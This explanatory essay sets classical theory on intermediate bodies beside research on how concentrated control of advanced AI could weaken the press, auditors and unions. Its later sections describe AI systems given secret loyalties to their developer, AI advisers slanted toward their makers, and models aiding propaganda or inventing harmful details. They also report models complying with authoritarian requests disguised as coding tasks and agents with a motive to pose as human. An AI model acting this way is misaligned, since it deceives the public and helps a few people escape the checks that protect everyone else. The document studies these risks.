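# How concentrated control of AI could weaken the press, auditors and unions

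## Bodies that check power, and the theory of the atomised society

An intermediate body is an organisation that stands between individuals and the state or a dominant firm, and that can act against the wishes of either. Newspapers, audit offices, trade unions, churches, bar associations and universities are all intermediate bodies. Political theorists have argued since the eighteenth century that people who lose such organisations become easy to rule badly. Atomisation is the loss of the associations through which people act together, which leaves each person to face power alone. The argument has returned because a few companies and governments control the most advanced AI, and some writers think they could use it to weaken the bodies meant to check them.

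The press constrains power by informing people. A minister who takes a bribe risks little while only he and the briber know about it. Once a newspaper prints the story, voters, prosecutors and rivals can all act on it, and each knows that the others know. Auditors constrain power by checking an organisation's claims, such as that its accounts balance or that a bridge will carry lorries. An auditor with no stake in the answer examines the evidence and then signs or refuses to sign. Unions constrain power by withholding work. An owner can find a same-day replacement for one welder who objects to an order, but not for four hundred who stop work together.

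The press, auditors and unions depend on each other. Reporters work from audit reports, an auditor's findings matter mostly because somebody publishes them, and a strike is much weaker if nobody hears about it. These bodies can make a problem harder for a government to ignore, but they can't give it orders. They can do this only as long as they can survive without the consent of whoever they are checking.

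### The four supports of independence

Survival without consent rests on money, access to information, legal protection, and members or staff who can refuse.

The independence of these bodies depends most obviously on money. A weekly paper that earns half its revenue from one supermarket chain will hesitate to run a story about the chain's meat counter, while a paper with eight thousand subscribers can risk offending any one of them. Access to information matters most to auditors, because an accountant who asks for bank statements and receives a spreadsheet typed up by the finance director has nothing to check it against. Legal protection matters once a body has made an enemy. A bus driver can openly recruit colleagues to a union if the law forbids the company to sack her for it, but otherwise she has to do it quietly. Independence also depends on whether individuals can refuse orders. A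 junior auditor whose manager tells her to sign off a stock count she never saw can refuse much more easily if another firm would hire her next week.

A body that checks power can partly replace one kind of support with another. A newspaper that loses its advertisers may survive on income from readers, but that income won't help if a court can shut the paper down. Anyone who wants to weaken such a body will therefore look for the support it can least replace. They may want to close it outright, but capturing it often works better. A captured body continues to exist in form but serves those it is meant to check. Because the newspaper still comes out and the audit firm still signs the accounts, people stay reassured when a closure would have alarmed them.

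### Montesquieu and Tocqueville

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu distinguished two kinds of rule by one person. As Liberty Fund's *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers* summarises the distinction, a monarch governs by fixed laws and a despot by will and caprice. Montesquieu reasoned that laws stay fixed only if the ruler's power has to pass through "intermediate, subordinate, and dependent powers": the nobility above all, then the clergy and the privileged cities. He also wanted high courts to keep the laws and revive forgotten ones, since he thought the nobles too ignorant and idle for the work. He warned that a kingdom that abolished the privileges of lords, clergy and cities would soon become either a popular state or a despotism.

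The word "dependent" makes it awkward to read Montesquieu as a theorist of independence. In the monarchy he describes, the prince is the source of all power and the nobles get theirs from him, but they are protected because he cannot easily take it back. Montesquieu had inherited the post of deputy president of the Bordeaux parlement, a high court, from an uncle, so he was to some extent defending his own kind. He also thought that a bad barrier against arbitrary rule was better than none. He considered the power of the church dangerous in a republic, but in Spain and Portugal, which had lost their old laws, it was the only barrier left.

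His better-known remedy is the separation of powers, in which different bodies make the laws, carry them out and judge by them, and the law binds all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Baron de Montesquieu, Charles-Louis de Secondat* describes it as his best defence against despotism, which he saw as a constant danger to every government not already despotic. Separation divides the central state against itself, whereas lords and cities had checked it from outside. Both kinds of check rest on the same reasoning, that everyone with power pushes it as far as it will go, so "power should be a check to power". He also noticed that the princes of Europe who aimed at arbitrary rule began by gathering the magistracies and the great offices of state into their own hands.

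The French nobility had lost the position that Montesquieu relied on by the time Alexis de Tocqueville wrote *Democracy in America* (1835–40), and Tocqueville asked what could check power in its place. Aristocracy had linked everyone from the peasant to the king in a chain of patronage and duty, and equality broke the chain. Equality left people free, fairly comfortable and inclined to what he called individualism, a calm habit of withdrawing into one's circle of family and friends and leaving the wider society to itself. He distinguished this from selfishness, which he thought was as old as the world.

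In Tocqueville's account, equality sets people side by side with nothing to tie them together. A despot then puts up barriers to keep them apart, because he sees their separation as the best guarantee of his own survival. Tocqueville therefore already describes both an unintended social drift and a deliberate policy.

Tocqueville's answer was association, and his best example is American temperance. When he first heard that a hundred thousand Americans had publicly sworn off spirits, he thought it was a joke and could not see why they didn't drink water quietly at home. Later he understood that combining had made them a power that others could see from a distance and would listen to. In France, he guessed, each of them would have written separately to the government, asking it to watch the taverns. He feared that the more a government does in place of associations, the more people lose the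 idea of combining, and the more they then need the government to do.

Tocqueville argued that people of small means who live far apart cannot easily meet, so they can act together only if something, such as a newspaper, puts the same thought in front of all of them at once. "Newspapers make associations, and associations make newspapers", he wrote. He thought America had so many papers because its towns and counties ran so much of their own business and needed to hear about it, and that people in France and England exaggerated how much a cut in press taxes would multiply their newspapers. If he was right, a newspaper's income depends partly on the health of other associations, and a country can lose its press without anyone attacking the press. He also observed that countries that ban political associations have few civil ones, and doubted that this was an accident.

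Near the end of the work, Tocqueville tries to describe a form of oppression for which he has no name. The Roman emperors were violent, but most of daily life lay outside their control. He lists a lack of information and poor administration among the things that would have stopped any past ruler from directing it. A despotism over equals would be milder and more extensive. He imagines an "immense and tutelary power" that sees to everyone's security and pleasures, treats them as permanent children and covers society with a net of small, detailed rules. It seldom forces people to act but constantly restrains them from acting. It could easily coexist with elections, since people would leave their dependence only long enough to choose a master.

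He saw associations, a free press and the courts as counterweights to this. An association gives ordinary people the protection a great noble once had on his own, because a government cannot dispose of it at will or oppress it without an outcry. The press lets the weakest person appeal to the whole nation, and courts must take up even the smallest grievance brought to them. He also gave what may be the clearest early statement of what independence means. Aristocratic officials had restrained the crown because most of them owed their power to birth, and so the government "could not make or unmake them in an instant". He hoped elected officers might be equally hard to remove. His support for these claims is mostly a traveller's comparison of three countries and very good reasoning from it, which can suggest a hypothesis but does little to confirm it.

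### Arendt on isolation, loneliness and terror

Hannah Arendt, a German-Jewish philosopher who had fled the Nazis, published *The Origins of Totalitarianism* in 1951. In *Ideology and Terror*, a 1953 essay that she later added to the book as a chapter, she argued that Nazi and Stalinist rule was a new form of government rather than an extreme form of tyranny. A tyrant rules without law and in his own interest, whereas a totalitarian ruler claims to carry out a higher law, that of Nature for the Nazis and of History for the Bolsheviks. This law condemns whole races or classes, whatever their members have done, and the ruler uses terror to carry out the sentence. A tyrant uses terror against his opponents and needs it less once they are gone, but Arendt argued that total terror reaches its height only after opposition has disappeared.

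Such a government can ignore legal protections without repealing them. The Nazis never revoked the Weimar constitution, and the Soviet rulers defied the constitution they had issued in 1936. A newspaper or a union could therefore lose its protection in practice even though the law still grants it.

Arendt's account of isolation connects all this to associations. She argues that power comes from people acting together, so "isolated men are powerless by definition" (quoted in Brain Pickings, 2016), and every tyranny tries to isolate people. Isolation in her sense is a political condition. Someone who may not organise or speak in public can still have a family, a trade and friends, and Rozenberg Quarterly's *Hannah Arendt’s Theory of Totalitarianism* stresses that private relations survive this kind of isolation. Totalitarian rule depends on loneliness, a deeper condition in which a person loses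 the sense of belonging to a world shared with others, both at home and in public.

She describes the difference between tyranny and totalitarianism in terms of space. Tyranny tears down the fences of law between people and leaves a desert, where they can still move about, though in fear and suspicion. Totalitarian terror presses them together in a "band of iron" until no space remains between them. This usefully corrects the word "atomised", which suggests people sitting alone in separate rooms. The subjects of a totalitarian state may spend every evening at a meeting, but they can no longer start anything together without being ordered to.

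The Hannah Arendt Center's *Loneliness in the 20th Century* (2020) quotes Arendt's view that loneliness, once confined to marginal conditions such as old age, had become an everyday experience for growing masses of people, and that this prepared them for totalitarian domination. The regimes then turned an occasional experience into a permanent state. This is hard to test because hardly anyone was measuring loneliness in the 1920s, and some historians have criticised her handling of evidence more generally (John Lukacs thought her treatment of the Soviet Union superficial). Membership of clubs, parties and unions is easier to measure because the lists survive.

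### Kornhauser's four societies

The American sociologist William Kornhauser tried to make the theory definite enough to test. In *The Politics of Mass Society* (1959), he compared support for communism and fascism in a range of countries with their rates of urbanisation, industrialisation, employment, suicide and homicide. He defined a mass society as one in which large numbers of people are "not integrated into any broad social groupings, including classes" (quoted in Mennell, *The Social Bases of Democracy Revisited*, 2017). A society can be very large without being a mass society, and the "mass" is not the working class.

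Kornhauser found two complaints about mass society in the older literature and thought both had some merit. Aristocratic critics such as José Ortega y Gasset feared that elites had become too exposed to passing shifts in public mood. Democratic critics feared that ordinary people had become too easy for elites to mobilise. Marx had compared the French peasants who backed Louis Napoleon to potatoes in a sack, all alike and pressed together but with no means of organising. Kornhauser took one variable from each complaint. The first, accessibility, is how easily ordinary people can influence the elite or enter it. The second, availability, is how easily an elite can mobilise ordinary people, and it is high where people have few attachments of their own. Combining high and low levels of each variable gives four types of society.

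| | Ordinary people hard to mobilise | Ordinary people easy to mobilise |
|---|---|---|
| **Elites hard to reach** | Communal society | Totalitarian society |
| **Elites easy to reach** | Pluralist society | Mass society |

A communal society is roughly the traditional society of villages and inherited rank. Lords and peasants have little contact. The lord does not answer to the peasants, but he cannot easily mobilise them either, because their first loyalty is to kin, parish and custom.

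In a pluralist society, ordinary people have access to those who govern but are hard to mobilise, because they belong to unions, congregations, parties and clubs that compete for their loyalty. Kornhauser emphasises the independence of these groups, which keep the elite accessible because the elite does not run them. The groups also protect both ordinary people and the elite. A demagogue has to get past a union's officials to reach its members, and the members' anger reaches the government as a demand that can be negotiated.

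A mass society still has open elites, but it has lost most of the groups that stood between national organisations and families. National organisations grow more centralised and families have few ties beyond themselves, so leaders and the public each try to manipulate the other directly. The press may still exist, and even flourish, but as a way for a few people to address millions who cannot respond collectively.

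Totalitarian society has the same available population, but its elite is out of reach. It may have many organisations, but the elite dominates them, so they keep people away from it instead of giving them access. A union that belongs to the ruling party, for example, carries orders down and sends nothing back up. This is capture on the scale of a whole society. The elite's inaccessibility also explains how the Soviet Union could have a highly atomised population and few spontaneous mass movements, since a movement needs an elite within reach as well as people ready to join.

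Kornhauser thought that societies could move through this table, from pluralist to mass and possibly on to totalitarian, and he named some causes. One is the sudden introduction of popular rule in a country used to autocracy. Another is urbanisation so fast that people leave their old associations before new ones have formed; the speed matters, not the level. Fast industrialisation has a similar effect where workers come straight from the countryside and the authorities repress new unions. Mennell adds the closure of industry, where the unions disappear too, and points to the large majorities for leaving the European Union in the north of England in 2016. This evidence is suggestive at most, because those regions differed from London in many other ways and a vote to leave the European Union is not a totalitarian movement.

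Mennell thinks a society recovers from atomisation more slowly than it falls into it. The network of groups that holds a pluralist society together grows over generations, and often depends on a lucky balance between rival blocs that neither planned. If so, a union federation is much harder to rebuild than to destroy.

There are other reasons for caution. Mass movements have also flourished where cities and factories were scarce, in the Middle East for example, so rapid urbanisation cannot be a necessary cause. The picture of mass society also comes partly from an accident of vocabulary. *The Theory of Mass Society* observes that "mass communications" and "mass society" were separate ideas, but the shared word helped to fuse complaints about the content of newspapers and television with fears about a defenceless public. A more serious gap is that Kornhauser's scheme gives much less weight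 to what groups want than to whether they are independent of the elite. It would class a country with many clubs as pluralist even if the clubs' members despised democracy.

When the organisations between citizens and the state weaken, ordinary people lose more than elites do. *The Mass Society Paradigm of Democratic Politics* points out that elites outside government have little trouble influencing it, while ordinary people are easily overwhelmed and often feel that they have nowhere to turn. If the local newspaper closes, for example, a bank can still telephone the minister, but its customers can't.

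### What different regimes do with their checks

Kornhauser's table has no good place for a very common sort of dictatorship, one that leaves some groups alone but answers to none of them. Juan Linz, a Spanish political scientist, described it from the case of Franco's Spain in the 1960s and generalised it in *Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes* (1975). An authoritarian regime in his sense permits limited pluralism. The church, the army, landowners and business families keep their own organisations and some influence with the ruler's permission, but cannot hold him to account. Such regimes have a general outlook more than a worked-out ideology, and usually prefer their subjects to stay out of politics. A totalitarian regime mobilises its subjects, and abolishes independent groups or absorbs them into its own. Franco's Spain did some of both, forcing workers and employers into the same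 state-run syndicates and outlawing strikes, but letting Catholic organisations keep much of their independence.

After the Cold War, many governments held elections they could lose but worked to make losing unlikely. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way called this competitive authoritarianism in a 2002 article and a 2010 book. The formal checks exist and the opposition uses them, but the incumbent breaks the rules so often that the contest is unfair. Levitsky and Way describe a continuing struggle over elections, the legislature, the courts and the media. The incumbent usually uses routine measures such as tax inspections, libel suits, or state advertising that goes only to friendly papers. In terms of the four supports, the incumbent attacks an organisation's money and legal protection first, and allows the organisation itself to continue to exist.

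Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman, in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) and *Spin Dictators* (2022), distinguish autocrats who rule by fear from those who rule by manipulating information. They start from the fact that the public cannot directly see whether a ruler is competent, so it judges by its living standards and by what it hears. A smaller, better-informed group could tell the rest what it knows. The older kind of dictator openly terrifies everyone into silence. The newer kind buys off or censors the informed minority, fills television with his own successes, and keeps violence rare and deniable, because open repression would show the public that something was wrong. Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore is their early model. Such a ruler may well leave a small critical newspaper open, because few people read it and he can point to it when foreigners ask about press freedom.

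This is much closer to Tocqueville's mild despotism than to Arendt's band of iron, but the shift can reverse. Russia looked for years like a case of rule by information, then moved a long way back towards fear after 2022. The categories also overlap. Levitsky and Way classify governments by how unfair political competition is, and Guriev and Treisman by the means of control, so one government can fit both categories.

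| Regime | Press | Auditors | Unions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralist | Has many owners, and can attack the government and keep publishing | Report to a legislature, to shareholders or to the public | Choose their own leaders and may strike lawfully |
| Authoritarian (Linz) | Works under censorship, with some room for tolerated groups such as a church | Check the ruler's subordinates and stop short of the ruler | Face a ban, or give way to state-run syndicates |
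| Totalitarian | Speaks for the ruling party | Give way to the party's own inspectors | Disappear into a single party organisation |
| Competitive authoritarian (Levitsky and Way) | Stays legal, and struggles with lawsuits, inspections and lost advertising | Keep their offices while loyalists take the senior posts | Stay legal, and face pressure or favours according to their politics |
| Rule by manipulated information (Guriev and Treisman) | Mostly takes the ruler's money, while a few small critics survive | Lend an air of competence and keep off damaging subjects | Survive if they stay small or their leaders come to terms |

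All of these authors write about the press, so the claims about it are well supported. The literature on dictatorship pays little attention to auditors, so what each type of regime implies for them is largely an inference from how such regimes treat courts and other official watchdogs.

### Two claims that evidence can test

The theory makes two causal claims, and they are easy to run together because the same people tend to make both.

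One claim is that weak associations let such regimes arise. This is Kornhauser's main thesis, and Arendt's when she writes about loneliness. If it is right, then in the years before a takeover, towns and countries with few clubs, unions and newspapers should give an anti-democratic movement more support than places with many. The evidence has to predate the regime, because a later count would also reflect the damage the regime did to associations. If a movement recruited fastest in the towns with the most clubs, that would count against the claim, at least in its simple form.

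The other claim is that such regimes destroy associations to stay in power. The evidence on this comes after the takeover, from the order in which a government moves against different bodies and the support it removes from each. If a government took over even harmless groups such as choirs and chess clubs, that would be strong evidence for the claim. The autocrats Guriev and Treisman describe are a partial exception because they let a few critics survive, so for them the claim has to cover capture as well as destruction. A long-lived dictatorship that left large, independent unions and newspapers alone would be strong evidence against the claim.

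In the passage that Brain Pickings reproduces, Arendt wrote that isolation "may be" the beginning of terror and "always is" its result, a distinction that many of her readers have drawn less carefully. A regime can destroy independent associations even if their weakness did not help it take power. If weak associations do help such regimes take power, a country with strong unions and a healthy press has some protection in advance. If associations matter only afterwards, their strength will not keep the regime out, but the government will need longer to subdue them. Germany between 1919 and 1935 is the usual test case because it has records from before and after a takeover.

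## Why control of advanced AI might weaken these bodies

Tocqueville, Arendt and Kornhauser all assumed that a ruler needs many other people. Tocqueville's despot wanted his subjects kept apart but still depended on their taxes, and even a totalitarian elite needs people to staff its secret police. The main argument about AI, which has five steps, is that this need could shrink or disappear, and that the press, auditors and unions would then lose much of their leverage.

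1. Rulers and firms need the labour, taxes, obedience and information of many people.
2. Bodies that check power draw much of their leverage from that need, because they help people to withhold what the ruler or firm wants.
3. Advanced AI may come to do what those people do, on the orders of whoever controls it.
4. The ruler or firm then needs fewer people, and loses less by ignoring, capturing or closing the bodies that act for them.
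5. People who have lost their leverage may be unable to get it back. This is lock-in, a distribution of power that those without it can no longer reverse.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues defend the claims about need, replacement and lost leverage. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, covers who would control the replacements and how those people might use them to seize power. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers the whole sequence and treats lock-in more fully than the other two.

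### What rulers need people for

A government that lives on income tax has a selfish reason to keep its people healthy, educated and at work. Kulveit and colleagues adopt the historian Charles Tilly's idea that states became more responsive as they came to depend on their subjects for money and soldiers. As evidence that states are less responsive without this dependence, they point to rentier states, which live on oil or other outside income. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the leading families, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lived on the profits of AI companies to behave in much the same way.

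The comparison with oil states is suggestive but imperfect. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably in part because its parties, unions and newspapers were well established before the oil arrived. If so, a state that stopped depending on its people would do the most damage where such institutions are new or already weak. But Norway still needed its people to work and pay tax, so it provides little evidence of what happens when a state can do without them.

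Soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. If it treats them or their families too badly, they might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and might let a state stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter. They also expect unions to lose leverage wherever employers can use AI instead of workers.

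The argument fits unions best, since their power comes largely from their members' ability to withhold work. Newspapers and auditors, which have no comparable labour to withdraw, rely on voters, shareholders or prosecutors to act on their findings, so they lose leverage when those people do. A newspaper could still prove that a minister took a bribe, but the story would hurt him less if he no longer needed the voters' taxes or the loyalty of the police.

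Replacing staff with AI would also leave reporters and auditors with fewer sources. Reporters rely on officials who call them, and auditors rely on clerks who admit that the figures are wrong. A ministry that runs on AI systems and thirty officials has far fewer such people than one that employs three thousand. Automation inside a government or company could therefore weaken the press and auditors even if no AI ever wrote a news story or checked a set of accounts. This is an inference, and nobody has yet observed it at that scale.

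Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and the culture can harm one another as easily as they can keep each other in order, so a failure in one can spread. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape government policy and public attitudes for decades. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and governments face similar incentives to replace people with AI, so several checks could weaken at once. The press, auditors and unions are especially exposed because each relies on the others.

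### Who would control the replacements

Machines have replaced workers for centuries without ending the need for workers. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into harder ones, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. Experts disagree widely about when this might happen. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047 and a 50% chance that it would automate every occupation by 2116. The two questions are similar, so the 69-year gap between the answers is a good reason not to rely heavily on either date.

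Replacing workers with AI doesn't concentrate power on its own. If everyone had the same AI workforce, a union or a small newspaper could use one too. But Forethought argues that control may end up with a few company executives or officials. Few organisations can build the most advanced models, and rising costs or government centralisation could reduce the number further. Once AI does AI research better than human experts, the leading project might improve its systems so fast that rivals could not catch up. Its chief executive, or an official, could then demand sole use of the best systems on grounds of security or productivity.

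80,000 Hours explains that this would be new because large undertakings have so far needed many workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Anyone who runs an undertaking of that size has to persuade many people that it is acceptable, or at least not bad enough to quit over. A small group with a very large AI workforce could do work on that scale without persuading so many people.

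*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, is a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research about internal deployment, meaning the use of an AI system only within the company that developed it. The most capable systems exist inside companies before anyone else can use them, and competition may give companies reasons never to release some of them. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could build up power this way without outsiders detecting it. Reporters and evaluators would be examining the public system while the company used a more capable one.

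### Power grabs, money and epistemic interference

80,000 Hours describes three ways that a few people could turn an advantage in AI into political control.

One possibility is a power grab, in which somebody uses AI to take over an existing institution. A head of state might have military AI systems trained to obey him instead of the law. A developer might give its systems secret loyalties, so that they appear to serve a government but advance the developer's interests. Someone with a large lead in hacking might seize or disable many military systems at once. 80,000 Hours concedes that mature democracies almost never have coups, but says a few battalions have sometimes taken a country because the rest of the army did not intervene. It argues that automated forces would reduce the number of people a plotter has to win over.

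Wealth from AI could also weaken these bodies. If AI companies paid most of a country's tax, its government would have a strong reason to please them and less reason to please its voters. A company that held a monopoly on the best AI for long enough might become richer than the rest of the world combined. A smaller fortune is much more plausible and could still do harm, because it would be enough to buy a newspaper, hire every expert in a field or pay for a long lawsuit.

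The route that bears most directly on the press and auditors is epistemic interference. This is the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. 80,000 Hours gives four possible causes:

- Companies and governments hide what their AI can do and how they use it.
- Events move so fast that only people with the best AI can follow them.
- People come to rely on AI advisers whose advice favours the companies that made them.
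- Those with the most computing power run persuasion campaigns aimed at particular legislators or at the public.

Concentrated control of AI could weaken the press, auditors and unions with or without a deliberate attack. An AI adviser could favour its maker because the company trained it to, or because nobody thought carefully about what the training would reward. A reporter using it to understand a merger would see the same advice either way. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, a president proposes to block such a merger, but economic models built on the company's own systems predict disaster, and the proposal is quietly dropped.

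The organisation calls this the least studied of the three routes, and is unsure how well people would resist. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested whether AI models would help produce propaganda. It drew on more than 2,100 real information operations linked to authoritarian regimes, and asked 17 models from eight providers for help in four different ways. Most of the models helped at least some of the time. Some invented details that made the original claim more harmful, while others complied but toned it down. The test covers operations by one state to influence opinion in another, and it measures what models will write, not whether anyone believes it. It therefore supports the claim that propaganda will be cheap to produce, but not the much stronger claim that people will lose track of the truth.

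### Lock-in

Most governments that crushed the press and the unions eventually lost power, and their successors allowed both to return. 80,000 Hours gives three reasons why an AI-based regime might last longer. If AI did all the economic and military work, people would have no labour to withhold in a strike and could not mount an effective uprising. AI systems could also go on pursuing a dictator's aims after his death. And if one state dominated the world, no foreign rival could defeat it or shelter its exiles.

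These reasons depend on very different amounts of AI progress. Strikes could lose much of their force in particular industries long before an AI could faithfully govern on behalf of a dead ruler. Global dominance also requires one state to pull far ahead and stay there. Lock-in is the most speculative part of the argument because each reason for it depends on conditions that have never existed.

Long-lasting damage to these bodies would be serious even if it weren't permanent. Mennell argues that networks of associations grow much more slowly than they collapse, which gives some reason to expect such damage even without AI. If a country lost its experienced reporters, auditors and union organisers for thirty years, their successors would have nobody to learn from, and the loss would feel permanent to most of the adults who lived through it.

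### Erosion without a plan

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition alone could lead firms and governments to replace people, without anyone plotting a coup or running a persuasion campaign. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, also claim that harm can occur without intent, but they think AI damages journalism, universities and the law from within as people in those fields use it for ordinary work.

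Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as medicine or journalism. A newspaper is an organisation that puts the norms of journalism into practice. Those norms survive because experienced people pass them on and correct one another in daily work. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI interferes with this in three ways. Staff hand over to AI the tasks that used to build their skill, so expertise declines. Automated decisions remove the points at which somebody might have objected. People also deal with each other less, and so lose the trust and common purpose that an institution depends on.

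Hartzog and Silbey argue that machine-made text competes with reporting for attention and takes far more effort to refute than to produce. In their account, news organisations then adopt AI to survive, and their output becomes blander and less accurate. They also argue that good reporting takes the courage to ask questions that powerful people dislike, and that AI has no courage. They are describing the loss of one support of independence, staff who can refuse. A sub-editor who has spent five years tidying machine-written copy may have the legal right to object to a story without knowing enough to see what is wrong with it.

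Hartzog and Silbey open their article by accusing authoritarian leaders and technology oligarchs of using AI to hollow out public institutions, then argue that AI would do harm even if nobody wanted it to. These claims are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Limits on what a president may do with AI would not stop a well-meaning editor from gradually weakening her own newsroom by using it. More competition between developers wouldn't stop her either, because if Hartzog and Silbey are right, fifty rival AI companies could do as much damage as one.

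Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. His main question is "relative to what?", according to the abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* He thinks they compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to be. Real courts are slow and expensive, and real newspapers make mistakes and leave many subjects uncovered. According to Jotwell, he argues that people who can't afford a lawyer have to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help, so comparing AI with a competent lawyer is irrelevant. Perlman asks for calibration, which means judging each use of AI separately and considering when it might repair an existing fault.

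The legal scholar Paul Horwitz reviewed both pieces for Jotwell in April 2026. He notes that Suffolk has embraced AI and that Perlman credits Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with help in drafting the reply. Horwitz agrees that Hartzog and Silbey idealise institutions, but thinks that criticism partly misses their point, which concerns the social habits that give institutions authority. He doubts that AI started the decline. He thinks it is speeding up a collapse in respect for institutional roles that was already under way, and cites the revolt of *New York Times* reporters against the paper's opinion editor in 2020.

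Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, praises Hartzog and Silbey's article in *How Generative AI is destroying society* but thinks its criticism applies to today's generative systems, not to every possible kind of AI. That seems right, and it makes their phrase "death sentence" too strong. Perlman's question also matters greatly for the press, since many newspapers had lost their advertisers and much of their staff before ChatGPT appeared. Comparing newsrooms that use AI heavily with similar ones that hardly use it would reveal more than either side's general reasoning. Hartzog and Silbey have identified a plausible way for a newspaper to decay while remaining legally free and fully funded, but they have not established how often it happens.

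### Objections to the main argument

80,000 Hours accepts that advanced AI could stay spread among rivals, for instance if automated AI research speeds up progress only a little, so that no company can keep a large lead. Competition would then give the public better and better models, and people who hold power now would fight to keep newcomers from taking it. A newspaper investigating one developer could use another developer's model.

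The AI market is fairly concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces. That figure measures sales, however, and three firms that keep overtaking each other pose a very different risk from one that nobody can catch. Competition is a good reason to worry less about a coup by a single company, but it does little for a union, because an employer can replace union members with AI however many suppliers there are. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that competition protects people only if they can switch. It describes concentrated power as most harmful where the people affected can't understand a decision, negotiate terms, change provider or get a review.

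Watchdogs can use AI too. In 2023 *The New York Times* used an AI tool to search satellite images of southern Gaza for bomb craters, and reporters then checked the results by eye. In Chicago, the Invisible Institute, a non-profit newsroom, used machine learning to find complaints about missing-person cases in a huge collection of police misconduct files. The series it published with City Bureau won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024. Both projects predate today's models, which can read far more material. Audit firms can also use software to examine every entry in a ledger, where junior staff once checked a sample.

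These are real gains for bodies that have always had fewer staff than the organisations they examine, but they help most when the body already has the evidence. An auditor with excellent software still needs the bank statements, and a finance director can use the same software to make false ones more convincing. The balance also depends on who has the better model. If a developer keeps its best systems for itself, its critics will have to use weaker ones, quite possibly rented from the company they are investigating. 80,000 Hours proposes giving trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors access to the best capabilities when these are too dangerous to release widely. That would reduce the gap, but the bodies would depend on whoever grants the access.

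Many people would prefer the state to take firmer control of AI companies. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Forethought names government centralisation as one way control could narrow, and Stix and colleagues say that many concerns about internal deployment would remain if companies merged with government projects. Much depends on the form of control. A law that makes developers report to a legislature, a court and several independent evaluators adds people who can object, while an order that puts all the best models under one security official removes them. This is the difference that matters most for the press and auditors, and calling both measures "regulation" hides it.

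Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) raise the most useful objection in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which is that evidence for one step in a chain of argument doesn't automatically support the rest. People may hand many decisions to AI and still keep the right to take them back, other systems to switch to, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why all of these safeguards would fail, and even strong evidence that a few companies control the best AI doesn't explain that.

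*Who Can Say No?* (2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. To do this, they need information, authority, independence and time. An audit, a warning or a published report is not control in this sense. The press and most auditors have no authority to stop anything, so correction depends on whether a court, a regulator or a large enough group of voters or workers acts on their findings.

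The older theory of associations covers time less than any other condition. A newspaper may have money, sources, lawyers and brave reporters and still take four months to finish a difficult investigation. If a company can completely change its systems in four weeks, the story will describe systems that no longer exist. An evaluator who gets full access the night before a release also has too little time.

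### What developers tell their models to refuse

If AI systems take over work from soldiers and clerks, it matters whether the systems would refuse orders that a soldier or clerk might have refused. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic observes that people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even when the request comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, rules out using them to erode participation in civic processes.

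Such rules are promises about training, and models don't always behave as their developers intend. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on 576 requests for help with shifting power. The requests were split evenly among users who wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, users who wanted someone else to lose power, and users who wanted to take someone else's power for themselves. They also varied in the setting, the user's existing position and whether the loser was a person, a group or a whole society. Another 192 control requests shifted no power but were ones a cautious model might still decline, such as a request to explain how a kind of scam works.

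| What the user asked for | Average share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Something dubious that shifted no power | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused requests to take power from others more often than they refused the other two kinds of power-shifting request. Refusals also rose with the number of people who stood to lose power, from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when the target was a society. Still, the models gave at least some help with more than half of the requests to take power from a society.

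A low refusal rate isn't necessarily a failure here. Martorell and colleagues left out harmful and illegal means, so many of the requests describe ambitions that people may lawfully pursue. The models also answered only a single message, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check on eight models, turning reasoning on made refusals less common on average.

When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that the model refused roughly doubled for all three kinds of power-shifting request. After AI replaces staff, models may therefore be somewhat less likely to go along with such requests from other AI systems than from people. But Martorell and colleagues note that this also gives an agent a reason to pose as human.

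In Free Systems' *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall found that some models refused openly authoritarian requests, but every model complied when he hid the request in a coding task. A human programmer might also build part of a surveillance system without knowing what it was for, but a colleague could tell her. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examines the same weakness with 144 authoritarian requests in English, Chinese and French, reworded to see whether models still refuse.

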